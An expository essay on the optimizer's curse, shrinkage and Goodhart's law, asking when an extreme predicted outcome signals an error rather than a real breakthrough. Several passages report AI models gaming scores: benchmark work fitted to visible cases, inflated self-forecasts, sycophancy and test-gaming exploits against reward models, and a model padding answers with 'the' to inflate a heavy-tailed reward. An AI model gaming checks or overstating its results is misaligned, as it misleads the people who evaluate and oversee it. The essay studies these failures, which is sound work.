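# Implausibly good predicted outcomes as a warning sign of over-optimised plans

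## What makes a plan look implausibly good

A predicted outcome is implausibly good when it is so favourable that the prediction itself deserves suspicion. The problem arises when someone compares many options using an imperfect estimate and picks the one that scores highest. Investors do this with trading strategies, web companies with page designs, and AI developers with systems they train to earn a high score. Decision analysts and statisticians have studied parts of the problem for decades. It matters more when a planner can examine more options, because the planner is then more likely to find one that scores well because of an error in the estimate.

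Suppose a manufacturer uses planning software to redesign its supply network, choosing which warehouses to keep, which factory serves which customers, and which routes the trucks take. The company's past redesigns each cut costs by 3% to 8%. The software searches 10,000 plans and returns one with a predicted saving of 60%. Those past savings are realistic. In the textbook *Supply Chain Network Design*, Watson, Lewis and colleagues (2013), who built and sold such software, put the usual saving at 5% to 15% for a company that has not reviewed its network in several years.

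The 60% is the plan's score, or estimated value, U. A model, test or analyst gives the plan this number, and the software ranks the plan by it. The plan's true value, V, is how good it would really be by the standard its owners care about, which here is the money saved. Nobody can observe V directly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on decision analysis, treats it as the value someone would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The error is U − V, whatever its cause.

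Some of that error will be ordinary, such as a freight rate that somebody guessed slightly low. Some may be an exploit, a feature of the plan that raises its score without raising its true value. *supply chain network optimization* (2012), a post on a practitioner's blog, remarks that optimisation models are "superb at finding data errors that make costs too low". If a clerk enters one route as free by mistake, the winning plan will send a lot of goods down it, because plans that use the route appear to cost less. An exploit like this involves no dishonesty, though a dishonest planner could also add one on purpose.

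A planner can make large errors without being dishonest. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen AI models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. It scored the finished work on cases the models could see during development and again on hidden cases. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, work scored 18 points out of 100 higher on the visible cases. When asked to forecast their own hidden scores, the models guessed 21 points too high on average. Reviewers found models trying to raise their score without doing the engineering in only 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Much of the gap came from work that was fitted to the visible cases. For example, one model was told to speed up an interpreter for a small version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs and left the interpreter mostly unchanged.

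A plan is over-optimised if it won a search that pushed so hard for a high score that much of the plan's score is error. The auditor is the person or model that reviews a plan before the company accepts it. A flag is a rule that sends a plan with an extreme score to the auditor without rejecting it.

### Implausible compared with what

Sixty per cent is startling only by comparison, and the easiest comparison is with past results. Web companies have unusually good records of these because they run thousands of A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that gains in such tests are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. They therefore distrusted a 2023 article in which Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of web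 elements raised clicks by 55%. In three repeats on commercial sites, each with roughly two to three million users, the gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%.

The comparison can also expose implausibly bad results. Kohavi and colleagues also recount a test at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, where rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to lower the outcome by 15%. Staff thought the effect was implausibly large and called in a statistician, who noticed that the split between the two groups was off, and the cause turned out to be a bug.

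Past results are better evidence about a plan when they come from similar plans in similar circumstances. A company that reviews its network every quarter should expect less improvement from the next review than one that has just bought a competitor and has many duplicate facilities. If the 60% plan is of a kind the company has never tried, the record of 3% to 8% is weaker evidence against it.

A plan's score can also be compared with those of the other plans from the same search, as long as the comparison allows for how many there were. The best score tends to rise with the number of plans, even if they are all equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which every option has the same true value and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The best of three estimates is then about 0.85 too high on average, and the best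 of 30 is about 2 too high. Extending the calculation to 10,000 options gives a little under 4.

Now say the manufacturer's 10,000 plans have scores that average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of them should come out near 13%. That would beat everything in the company's records and still be quite ordinary for a search of that size. It would also be a poor guide to the real saving if most of the scatter is error. A winner at 60% is another matter. It lies more than 27 standard deviations above the average, so ordinary scatter is no explanation, and the plan must differ from its rivals in kind: a bug, an exploit or a real discovery. (This assumes bell-shaped scatter. Where the errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are less rare, the best score can land much further out by chance.)

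People who publish a surprising result often leave out how many things they tried. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, criticises a test in which changing a button from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" raised clicks by 75%. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But the write-up suggested that the company had looked at several pages. If it had looked at ten, the standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.5%, and the result would not be significant. The same problem arises with trading strategies in finance, and Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a performance measure that adjusts for the number of strategies tried.

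The strictest check on a plan's score is a ceiling, the best result that could legitimately be achieved, provided someone can calculate it independently of the score. A true ceiling can show that a score is wrong, while past results and rival plans can only make it look unlikely. Suppose fuel, wages and rent for the cheapest conceivable network come to 55% of what the manufacturer now spends. No plan can then save more than 45%, so a plan that scores 60% overstates its saving by at least 15 percentage points. More generally, if U is the score, V the true value and C the ceiling, then V ≤ C implies U − V ≥ U − C.

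Few ceilings are that firm. Cole and colleagues set one for each of their 26 tasks. Six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle, and six are estimated engineering bounds. Four add a margin to the best known result, eight rest on a reference solution or a model of what is attainable, and two are targets that the task authors chose. The researchers warn that good work may exceed some of these ceilings. An auditor can therefore treat a score above an exact answer as evidence of a fault, but a score above the best known result plus a margin may be a new record.

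### Discount, review, or avoid the top

The manufacturer could discount the estimate for its 60% plan, send the plan to review, or refuse to choose from the top of the ranking. People tend to lump these together as "being sceptical", but each changes something different.

When an analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. Discounting corrects for it by pulling each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates harder. The manufacturer might then budget for a saving of 12%. But if all the estimates are equally noisy and the prior expectations are the same, discounting doesn't change the order of the plans, so the company still carries out the same plan, including the free route.

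A review gives the company more information about a plan, but the plan's predicted outcome and ranking stay the same until the auditor finds an error, such as a zero in the freight table. Reviews take time, but this seems worthwhile for most extreme results. Kohavi recalls challenging many of them at Microsoft and Airbnb and finding a fault that invalidated the result in probably nine cases out of ten. His estimate is from memory and not based on a count, but it suggests why a company might be tempted to skip the review and reject anything that looks too good.

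Automatically rejecting extreme results would discard the few that are real. In 2012 an engineer at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a new way of displaying ad headlines, an idea that managers had put off for more than six months. Within hours, revenue rose enough to trigger a "too good to be true" alert. Such alerts usually indicate a bug, according to Kohavi and Thomke (2017) in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, but this gain was real. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and was the best revenue idea in Bing's history.

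Instead of taking the highest-scoring plan, the manufacturer could decide in advance to pick at random from, say, the best tenth of the plans its own staff might have proposed, which is roughly what a quantilizer does. It would then need neither an auditor nor a reason to suspect any particular plan. But it would usually pass over a genuine 60% saving as well as a false one.

Evidence for one of these responses often doesn't support the others. A proof that winning estimates are too high on average supports budgeting for 12%, but it gives no reason to think that an auditor would spot the free route, or that a random choice from the best tenth would have saved the company more.

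### Goodhart's law

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it in its popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, distinguished four ways in which this happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, later set them out more formally. In the manufacturer's terms they look like this:

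- Regressional: choosing the highest score also chooses favourable noise, so the winning plan leans on the freight rates that somebody guessed too low.
- Extremal: extreme scores lie where the usual link between score and value no longer holds, as when a cost formula that fits half-full warehouses meets a plan that crams everything into one.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Firms with few warehouses may have low costs because their customers live close together, and closing warehouses does not move the customers.
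- Adversarial: somebody with other goals takes advantage of the measure, like a haulier who quotes low to win the route and raises the price afterwards.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional and extremal failures require only that someone selects on a score. These are therefore the failures that concern high scores as such. Causal failures require someone to intervene in the system. Adversarial failures matter for flagging plans when the planner knows the rule. If every plan above 20% goes to review, a planner optimising for acceptance has a reason to return one at 19%.

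### What an extreme score can show

From a score of 60% the manufacturer can infer that something rare has happened. Exploits are rare and so are breakthroughs, and the practical question is whether the score helps to separate them. The odds break into two parts:

odds of exploit against breakthrough, given the score = (base rate of exploits ÷ base rate of breakthroughs) × (chance that an exploit scores this high ÷ chance that a breakthrough does)

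The base rate is how common each kind of plan is before anyone sees a score. Suppose one plan in 100 contains an exploit, one in 1,000 is a breakthrough, and both kinds are equally likely to reach 60%. Exploits then outnumber breakthroughs ten to one among plans that score 60%, but the ratio was the same before scoring, so the score doesn't help tell them apart. Flagging high scores would still be useful, because it would screen out the ordinary plans and leave a small group made up mostly of exploits, which someone would have to sort by other means. The score is evidence of an exploit rather than a breakthrough only if exploits are more likely to reach extreme scores. Which of these situations holds, and where, has to be established from evidence.

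An experiment with language models illustrates the difficulty. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They also trained an auditor to detect answers that exploited those weaknesses by reading the reward model's internal activity. They then took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with scores above 0.85. The genuine answers scored 0.91 on average and the exploits 0.89, but the auditor rated the genuine answers 89% likely to be genuine, on average, and the exploits 21%.

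The two groups had nearly the same scores largely because the researchers had picked both for scoring high. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an answer scoring above 0.85 is more likely to be an exploit than one scoring below. The share of exploits above 0.85 also depended heavily on the task. Among the high-scoring responses that Beigi and colleagues plotted, 74 of 106 were exploits where the weakness involved agreeing with the user, and 303 of 305 were exploits where it involved code that games its tests.

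## Why the best-scoring plan is usually overestimated

The best-scoring plan can fall short of its forecast even if it contains no exploit and the analysts had no bias towards optimism or pessimism. Picking the highest of several scores that contain ordinary error is enough to cause this. In a February 2026 post, *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines an evaluator comparing two charity programmes. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B 400, but the evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, giving estimates of 450 and 410. The evaluator therefore funds A, which saves 100 fewer lives than forecast.

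If the evaluator had underestimated A by 100 lives instead, B would have ranked first, and the mistake about A would have done no harm. Large overestimates tend to push a plan to the top of the list, where its owners act on them, but nobody rechecks a plan that a large underestimate has pushed down.

### The optimizer's curse, step by step

Smith and Winkler proved that this happens in general. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about their paper, has a short version of the proof. Let plan i have true value Vᵢ and score Uᵢ, and assume that every score is unbiased: if analysts repeated the whole analysis many times, plan i's score would average out at Vᵢ. Let k be the plan with the highest score and m the plan with the highest true value. They may be the same plan. Then

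Vₖ − Uₖ ≤ Vₖ − Uₘ ≤ Vₘ − Uₘ

The left inequality holds because k has the highest score, so Uₖ is at least as large as Uₘ. The right one holds because no plan has a higher true value than m. Plan m is the same plan in every repetition, whatever the scores, so its errors cancel and the right-hand side averages zero over the repetitions. The left-hand side, which is the true value of the chosen plan minus its score, must therefore average zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the best plan is certain to get the highest score. Smith and Winkler call the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

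The proof doesn't require the errors to be bell-shaped, independent or equal in size. But it shows only the direction of the disappointment. The size depends on how noisy the scores are, how many plans there are and how much the plans really differ.

### How many plans were in the search

In the earlier simple case, where all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is the average of the largest of n random errors. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found that the formula (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ comes very close to this average for any n from 2 to 100 million. The table shows the formula's results and the chance that the largest error is above 3.

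| Number of plans | Average error of the top plan | Chance that the top error exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

An auditor has good reason to be surprised when a single proposed plan scores 3 standard deviations above what such plans are worth. For the best of 1,000 plans, the same score is slightly lower than luck alone would usually produce. A score of 5 standard deviations would still be startling after a search of that size, since luck would produce one in only about 3,500 such searches. A flag triggered at a fixed score will therefore go off constantly when the planner searches widely and almost never when the planner compares a handful of options.

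The top error grows slowly, though. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for its average. Searching a million plans instead of a thousand raises the average from 3.24 to only about 4.9. (With heavy-tailed errors it can rise much faster.)

Plans are rarely all equally good, and real differences between them weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper illustrated this with three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The printed figures were too low because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler reported in a correction dated February 2007 after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to the problem.

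| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment, as printed | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The paper correctly concluded that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but it shrinks much more slowly. With true values one unit apart, a manager who relied on the printed figure would have subtracted less than half the necessary amount.

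### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

At a distance of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option nearly three times out of four and still expects too much from it by more than half a standard deviation. Forecasting the winner's value and choosing the winner are separate problems. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them with an identity:

(winner's score − winner's true value) − (winner's score − best plan's true value) = best plan's true value − winner's true value

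In titotal's example, programme A's score is 100 lives above its own true value and 50 above the true value of B, the better programme. A's true value is therefore 50 lives below B's. Decision theorists call the loss from funding A instead of B "regret".

Berman and colleagues then simulated experiments in which the options differed by various amounts, and compared several methods of correction. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the best estimate of the winner's value. This method chooses the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another. Uncorrected averages were best for choosing the winner, because they use all the data to make the choice. A company could sensibly use the raw scores to pick a plan and a corrected figure to budget for it.

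In *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly writes that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had independently found the same bias in a 2007 paper on decision trees, where an analyst picks the better-looking option at many branches and then adds up the expected payoffs. Gelman's description fits cases where the estimates are about equally noisy, but when some are much noisier than others, picking the highest raw score can also be a bad decision.

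### Regressional Goodhart and the size of the discount

Regressional Goodhart is the same effect, described in terms of the score. A score is the sum of true value and error, U = V + X, so a plan with a high U probably has a high V and probably has a high X too. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, whose height the post gives as 6′3″. Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of the four forms of Goodhart's law and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the measure and the goal are not exactly the same.

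A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that this effect isn't Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is about a statistical relationship that breaks down under pressure, but here the relationship between score and value holds even among high scores. Whichever label is right, we can use the relationship to work out how large the discount should be, because it holds.

Suppose that the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ². This is the prior, or what the analyst believes about the plans before seeing any scores. The errors in the scores follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and a plan's error doesn't depend on its true value. We want to find the expected true value of a plan that scores u.

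Write the true value as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, V = bU + R, and choose b so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. This requires b = Cov(V, U) ÷ Var(U). Since V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) = τ² and Var(U) = τ² + σ². For bell-shaped variables like these, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so R averages zero at every score. That leaves

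E[V | U = u] = u · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The rest of the score, u · σ² / (τ² + σ²), is expected error. Statisticians call this form of discounting shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. If the prior mean is not zero, the formula applies to the score's distance from that mean.

If τ = σ = 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. A plan that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4 and an expected error of 4. The expected error grows with the score but stays at half of it, so in this model a higher score is never a sign that error makes up a larger share of the score.

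The top-scoring plan still has the highest expected value. A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, while one that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the higher scorer is really better in about 69% of such pairs. If the owners reject it as too good to be true and take the lower scorer, they give up half a unit of value on average. Under this model, they have reason to discount the top plan's score but not to reject the plan.

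The formula does not include the number of plans compared. If the analyst's prior is correct, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 whether it beat two rivals or two thousand. A wider search makes scores this high more common, so the average winner is more overestimated, but the expected true value for a score of 4 stays the same. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) explains when this holds. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass a fixed rule, shrinkage needs no further correction for the selection. Shrinkage does need further correction if the company tests one change many times and uses only the tests that passed. By the same reasoning, the supply-chain manufacturer could simply shrink the score of a plan that beat 10,000 different plans. But if the planner ran a single plan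 through a noisy simulation fifty times and reported the best run, ordinary shrinkage would leave the estimate too high.

The formula also gives the manufacturer's budget of 12% for its 60% plan if the prior mean is 5% and the shrinkage factor is about one-eighth. That factor implies that the variance of the errors is about seven times that of the true savings. But a score this extreme is better evidence that the bell-shaped model is wrong than that the saving will be 12%.

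### When shrinkage changes the ranking

Shrinkage keeps plans in the same order when they share a prior and their scores are equally noisy. With unequal noise, the order can change. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Someone who takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

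titotal simulated the same problem with 30 charity programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. When all the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50, the top programme was typically about 50 lives worse than its estimate. The shrinkage factor here is 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8, and after titotal applied it, overestimates of the winner were no more common than underestimates.

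In a second simulation, half the programmes were "speculative", meaning they were no better on average but had errors four times as large. An evaluator who picked the highest raw estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. One who ignored the speculative programmes and took the best of the others saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage factor for a speculative programme is 100² / (100² + 200²) = 0.2, so its estimate must be four times as high as a well-evidenced programme's for the two to count as equally good. An evaluator who applied the shrinkage factors chose a well-evidenced programme about 90% of the time and did better on average than with any of the uncorrected strategies.

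The correction factor depends on the noise relative to the real differences between plans. If one kind of project has estimates that are twice as uncertain, but its true effects are also twice as spread out, its estimates need the same correction factor.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows which estimates are noisy. An evaluator who doesn't know has to infer it, partly from the scores. In titotal's second simulation, an unlabelled programme with an estimate of 200 lives has an expected true effect of about 85. One with an estimate of 300 has an expected true effect of about 81, because such a high estimate probably belongs to a speculative programme. Two bell curves of different widths can be enough to make a plan's expected value fall as its score rises. Denrell and Liu (2012) studied this kind of reversal in the relationship between performance and ability in *Top performers are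 not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

### Where the prior comes from

Shrinking every score and then choosing the plan with the highest shrunk estimate removes the average disappointment completely if the prior is right. A plan's shrunk estimate is by definition its expected true value given the scores, including for the plan that ranks first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that this procedure does at least as well on average as choosing the highest raw score. Both results depend on the prior matching the real spread of true values. If the prior is too wide, the analyst shrinks too little and some of the disappointment remains.

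Christian Smith, in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), objects that people often have no way of knowing that spread. Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts shrinkage for organisations with long records of both forecasts and results, but most philanthropic programmes have no such record. Smith considers the search for a prior a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. Asked for the chance that someone will develop a computer emulation of a whole brain within a lifetime, Smith might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, then settle on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A formula would treat that figure like any other probability. Smith would rather look for opportunities that seem good under several models, and test the models where possible.

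Bayesians reply that declining to state a prior doesn't avoid the problem. Taking a score of 4 at face value gives the same answer as shrinking it with an extremely wide prior, which is a strong assumption and usually a bad one. An informal discount also rests on a guess, and it is harder for other people to check than a stated prior. Using several models improves an estimate whether or not the plan was chosen for having the best score, so it doesn't address the bias that comes from selection.

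I find the reply convincing as a defence of shrinkage over doing nothing, but it doesn't make the prior any more accurate.

The discount depends heavily on the assumed spread of the true values. With errors of standard deviation 1, a score of 4 shrinks to 0.8 if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, to 2 if it is 1, and to 3.2 if it is 2. If the plans are equally noisy, the same one is chosen in all three cases. The dispute over priors therefore matters most to people who have to set a budget or compare a well-evidenced plan with a speculative one.

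As a partial remedy for an uncertain prior, Smith and Winkler suggest letting the current estimates help set it. The analyst then shrinks each score towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the scores. The analyst still needs some idea of how much of the scatter is error. titotal points out that errors are often correlated, because similar programmes share doubtful assumptions. Correlated errors weaken the curse, so an analyst who treats them as independent will discount the scores too much.

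According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse and relies largely on close scrutiny of its candidates. It does multiply the study-based estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Adding a full correction for the curse would correct for some of the same luck twice. The curse also affects everything above a cut-off, as well as the single winner. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reports Noah Haber's criticism that if GiveWell funds every programme above a cost-effectiveness threshold, the programmes that pass will tend to be those with lucky estimates.

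Conclusions about overestimation can depend heavily on the prior. In June 2026, titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applied a model of the curse to estimates of threats to humanity's survival. A respondent to *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* objected that the model draws threats from a power law in which highly probable ones are almost absent. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that a high estimate is probably a mistake.

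### Shrinkage in A/B tests

Web companies are in a better position, since they can estimate a prior from past experiments and check the shrunk estimates by running a test again. Mudd and colleagues did this with 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. They compared estimates from each original experiment with the result of its repeat. Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior for all experiments, had an average absolute error 12% lower than the raw results, and their own hybrid method had one 21% lower. The repeats were noisy too, so even a perfect estimate would not have matched them exactly.

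Under ordinary shrinkage the discount grows in proportion to the score, whereas under the hybrid method it grows at first and then fades towards zero. With τ = σ = 1, ordinary shrinkage reduces a score of 4 to 2 and a score of 10 to 5, while the hybrid method reduces them to about 3.2 and 9.6. Mudd and colleagues designed the hybrid method this way to make the estimates less sensitive to a wrong prior. When they tested both methods on Meta's experiments, ordinary shrinkage reduced the winners' scores too much, which they attributed to large true effects being more common than a bell curve allows.

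So the better method at Meta treated the most extreme scores as the most reliable. That suits Meta because its randomised experiments keep large errors rare, and a few of its ideas work unusually well. If large errors are more common than large true effects, the same method will make too small a correction to the scores that should be reduced most.

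## When a higher score stops meaning a better plan

When the errors in plans' scores are bell-shaped and don't depend on the plans' true value, the highest-scoring plan does worse than predicted but is still the best one to pick. Extremal Goodhart is a worse failure, in which the link between score and value no longer holds because extreme scores arise in circumstances unlike the ordinary ones where people observed the link.

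Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so a scout who knows only the heights of two people does well to pick the taller. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and would have struggled to play at all. Regression to the mean explains why a random seven-footer is worse than the best professional, but it doesn't predict that a man nearly two feet taller would play worse than almost anyone.

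Garrabrant's abstract example has the same structure. The score U and the value V each follow a bell curve and are positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points finds winners with higher U and higher V. With an enormous number of draws, the winner lies near the point on the circle's edge where U is highest and V is zero.

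Suppose that both variables have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5. Points with U = 3 then have an average V of about 2.4. The average peaks at 2.7 when U is about 3.7, then falls to 2.0 at U = 4.5 and zero at U = 5. Without the circle, the average V would keep rising with U. It would be 4 at U = 5, which is lower than the score because of regression to the mean.

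A search of a few hundred points would almost never reach the decline, and only about one point in 130 million has U above 4.5. Past data are therefore little help, because so few ordinary cases have extreme scores that all of them could be worthless without noticeably weakening the measured correlation.

### Which has the heavier tail

A score can also stop being useful without any boundary. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, assume only that each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, U = V + X. Because of this assumption, they classify the result as regressional Goodhart, although it can look a lot like Wadlow's case. If someone keeps every plan that scores above a threshold t and then raises t, whether the remaining plans get better depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

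A plan with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, so a better plan can pass with a smaller error. The table shows how many times more likely a plan worth 2 is to pass than a plan worth 0. The bell-curve errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed x with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold | Bell-shaped errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
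|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,700 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 80 million | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.06 |

If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a better plan's advantage in passing the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, so a higher threshold selects better plans. If errors are exponential, the advantage stays the same, and the average true value of the selected plans levels off if true values have light enough tails. If errors follow a power law, the advantage disappears, because an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 98. Good and ordinary plans then pass a very high threshold at almost the same rate, so the selected plans resemble a random sample of all plans.

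Thomas and Kwa proved a general version of the results in the two outer columns, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restated it. Here F̄(x) is the chance that a variable exceeds x, and we assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error:** if X is subexponential and tᵖ · F̄ᵥ(t) ÷ F̄ₓ(t) goes to zero for some p > 1, then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V] as t rises.
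- **Light-tailed error:** if F̄ₓ(t + 1) ÷ F̄ₓ(t) goes to zero and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity.

"Subexponential" means roughly that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them nearly always makes up almost all of it. The other condition in the heavy-tailed case is that large errors are more common than equally large true values, by more than a factor proportional to their size.

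The light-tailed case has a short proof. For any level c, plans worth less than c need an error at least one unit larger to pass the threshold t than plans worth more than c + 1. As t rises, that extra unit becomes arbitrarily improbable, so the share of selected plans worth less than c falls toward zero. This is true for every c, so the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit.

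The heavy-tailed proof takes more work because it must rule out plans that pass by combining a fairly large value with a fairly large error. That combination is the usual way to reach a high total with bell curves, but with heavy tails it is much rarer than a single huge error. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) illustrates the difference with groups of people. If a random group has a high average height, everyone in it is probably fairly tall, but if it has a high average number of Twitter followers, one member is probably famous.

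If true values and errors both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the tail of true values is clearly heavier, the theorem applies with the roles swapped, and very high scores come almost entirely from true value. Thomas and Kwa had in mind people who select AI-written research proposals by human ratings. Because nobody knows how the true value of such proposals varies, Thomas and Kwa advise making the raters' errors light-tailed to be safe.

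### How soon the decline begins

A theorem about a limit doesn't show how large a search has to be before the theorem matters, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, for values of n up to 65,536. In most of the simulations, true values had twice the standard deviation of the errors, so the score was a good guide in ordinary use. With bell-shaped errors, the selected candidate's true value kept rising with n. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, the true value rose at first and then started to decline when n was between about 100 and 1,000.

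El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the point where harm begins can vary greatly even when the score is equally accurate overall. They gave the errors a power-law tail and a standard deviation 1/256 as large as that of the true values. When true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, harm began at around the top 1 in 256 plans. When true values also followed a power law, but with a lighter tail than the errors, it began at around the top 1 in 4 million.

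The effect is called weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. In the strong case, score and true value are negatively correlated among the plans that pass the score threshold. A worse plan needs a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher bar also exceed it by more on average. For example, if the density of errors falls as 1/x⁴ and the threshold is 10, passing plans with a true value of 1 have an average score of 14.5, while those with a true value of 0 average 15.

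Heavy-tailed errors seem to be typical in careful scientific work. *Not Normal* (2016) compared repeated measurements of the same quantities and found that disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as a bell curve would predict. The study attributes part of this to mistakes and unknown problems, whose sizes appear to follow power laws.

Kwa and colleagues got a more reassuring result for two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They had the models score tens of thousands of texts, some random strings and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked bell-shaped, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A separate search for strings that Starling would overrate found only modest scores. These tests measured scores, not errors, but a light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed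 error.

Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to that behaviour. It can do this by very rarely producing a wildly overrated answer, even if its answers are no better on average than before. In a demonstration, they treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Late in training, the model filled its answers with "the" and its scores passed a billion.

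In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually made the true quality worse. According to the reassuring result, this should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### When the error depends on the value

A critical review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects mainly to the assumption that errors in a score are independent. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a score works in one setting and fails in another. Smiles on human-looking faces are good evidence of happy people, except in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert can judge an honest research proposal, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. The reviewer doubts that errors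 like these behave anything like independent noise.

Thomas and Kwa partly concede the point. More ambitious plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, so both their values and the errors in evaluating them vary more. But some excellent plans are easy to evaluate, such as a formal proof, which a computer can check efficiently.

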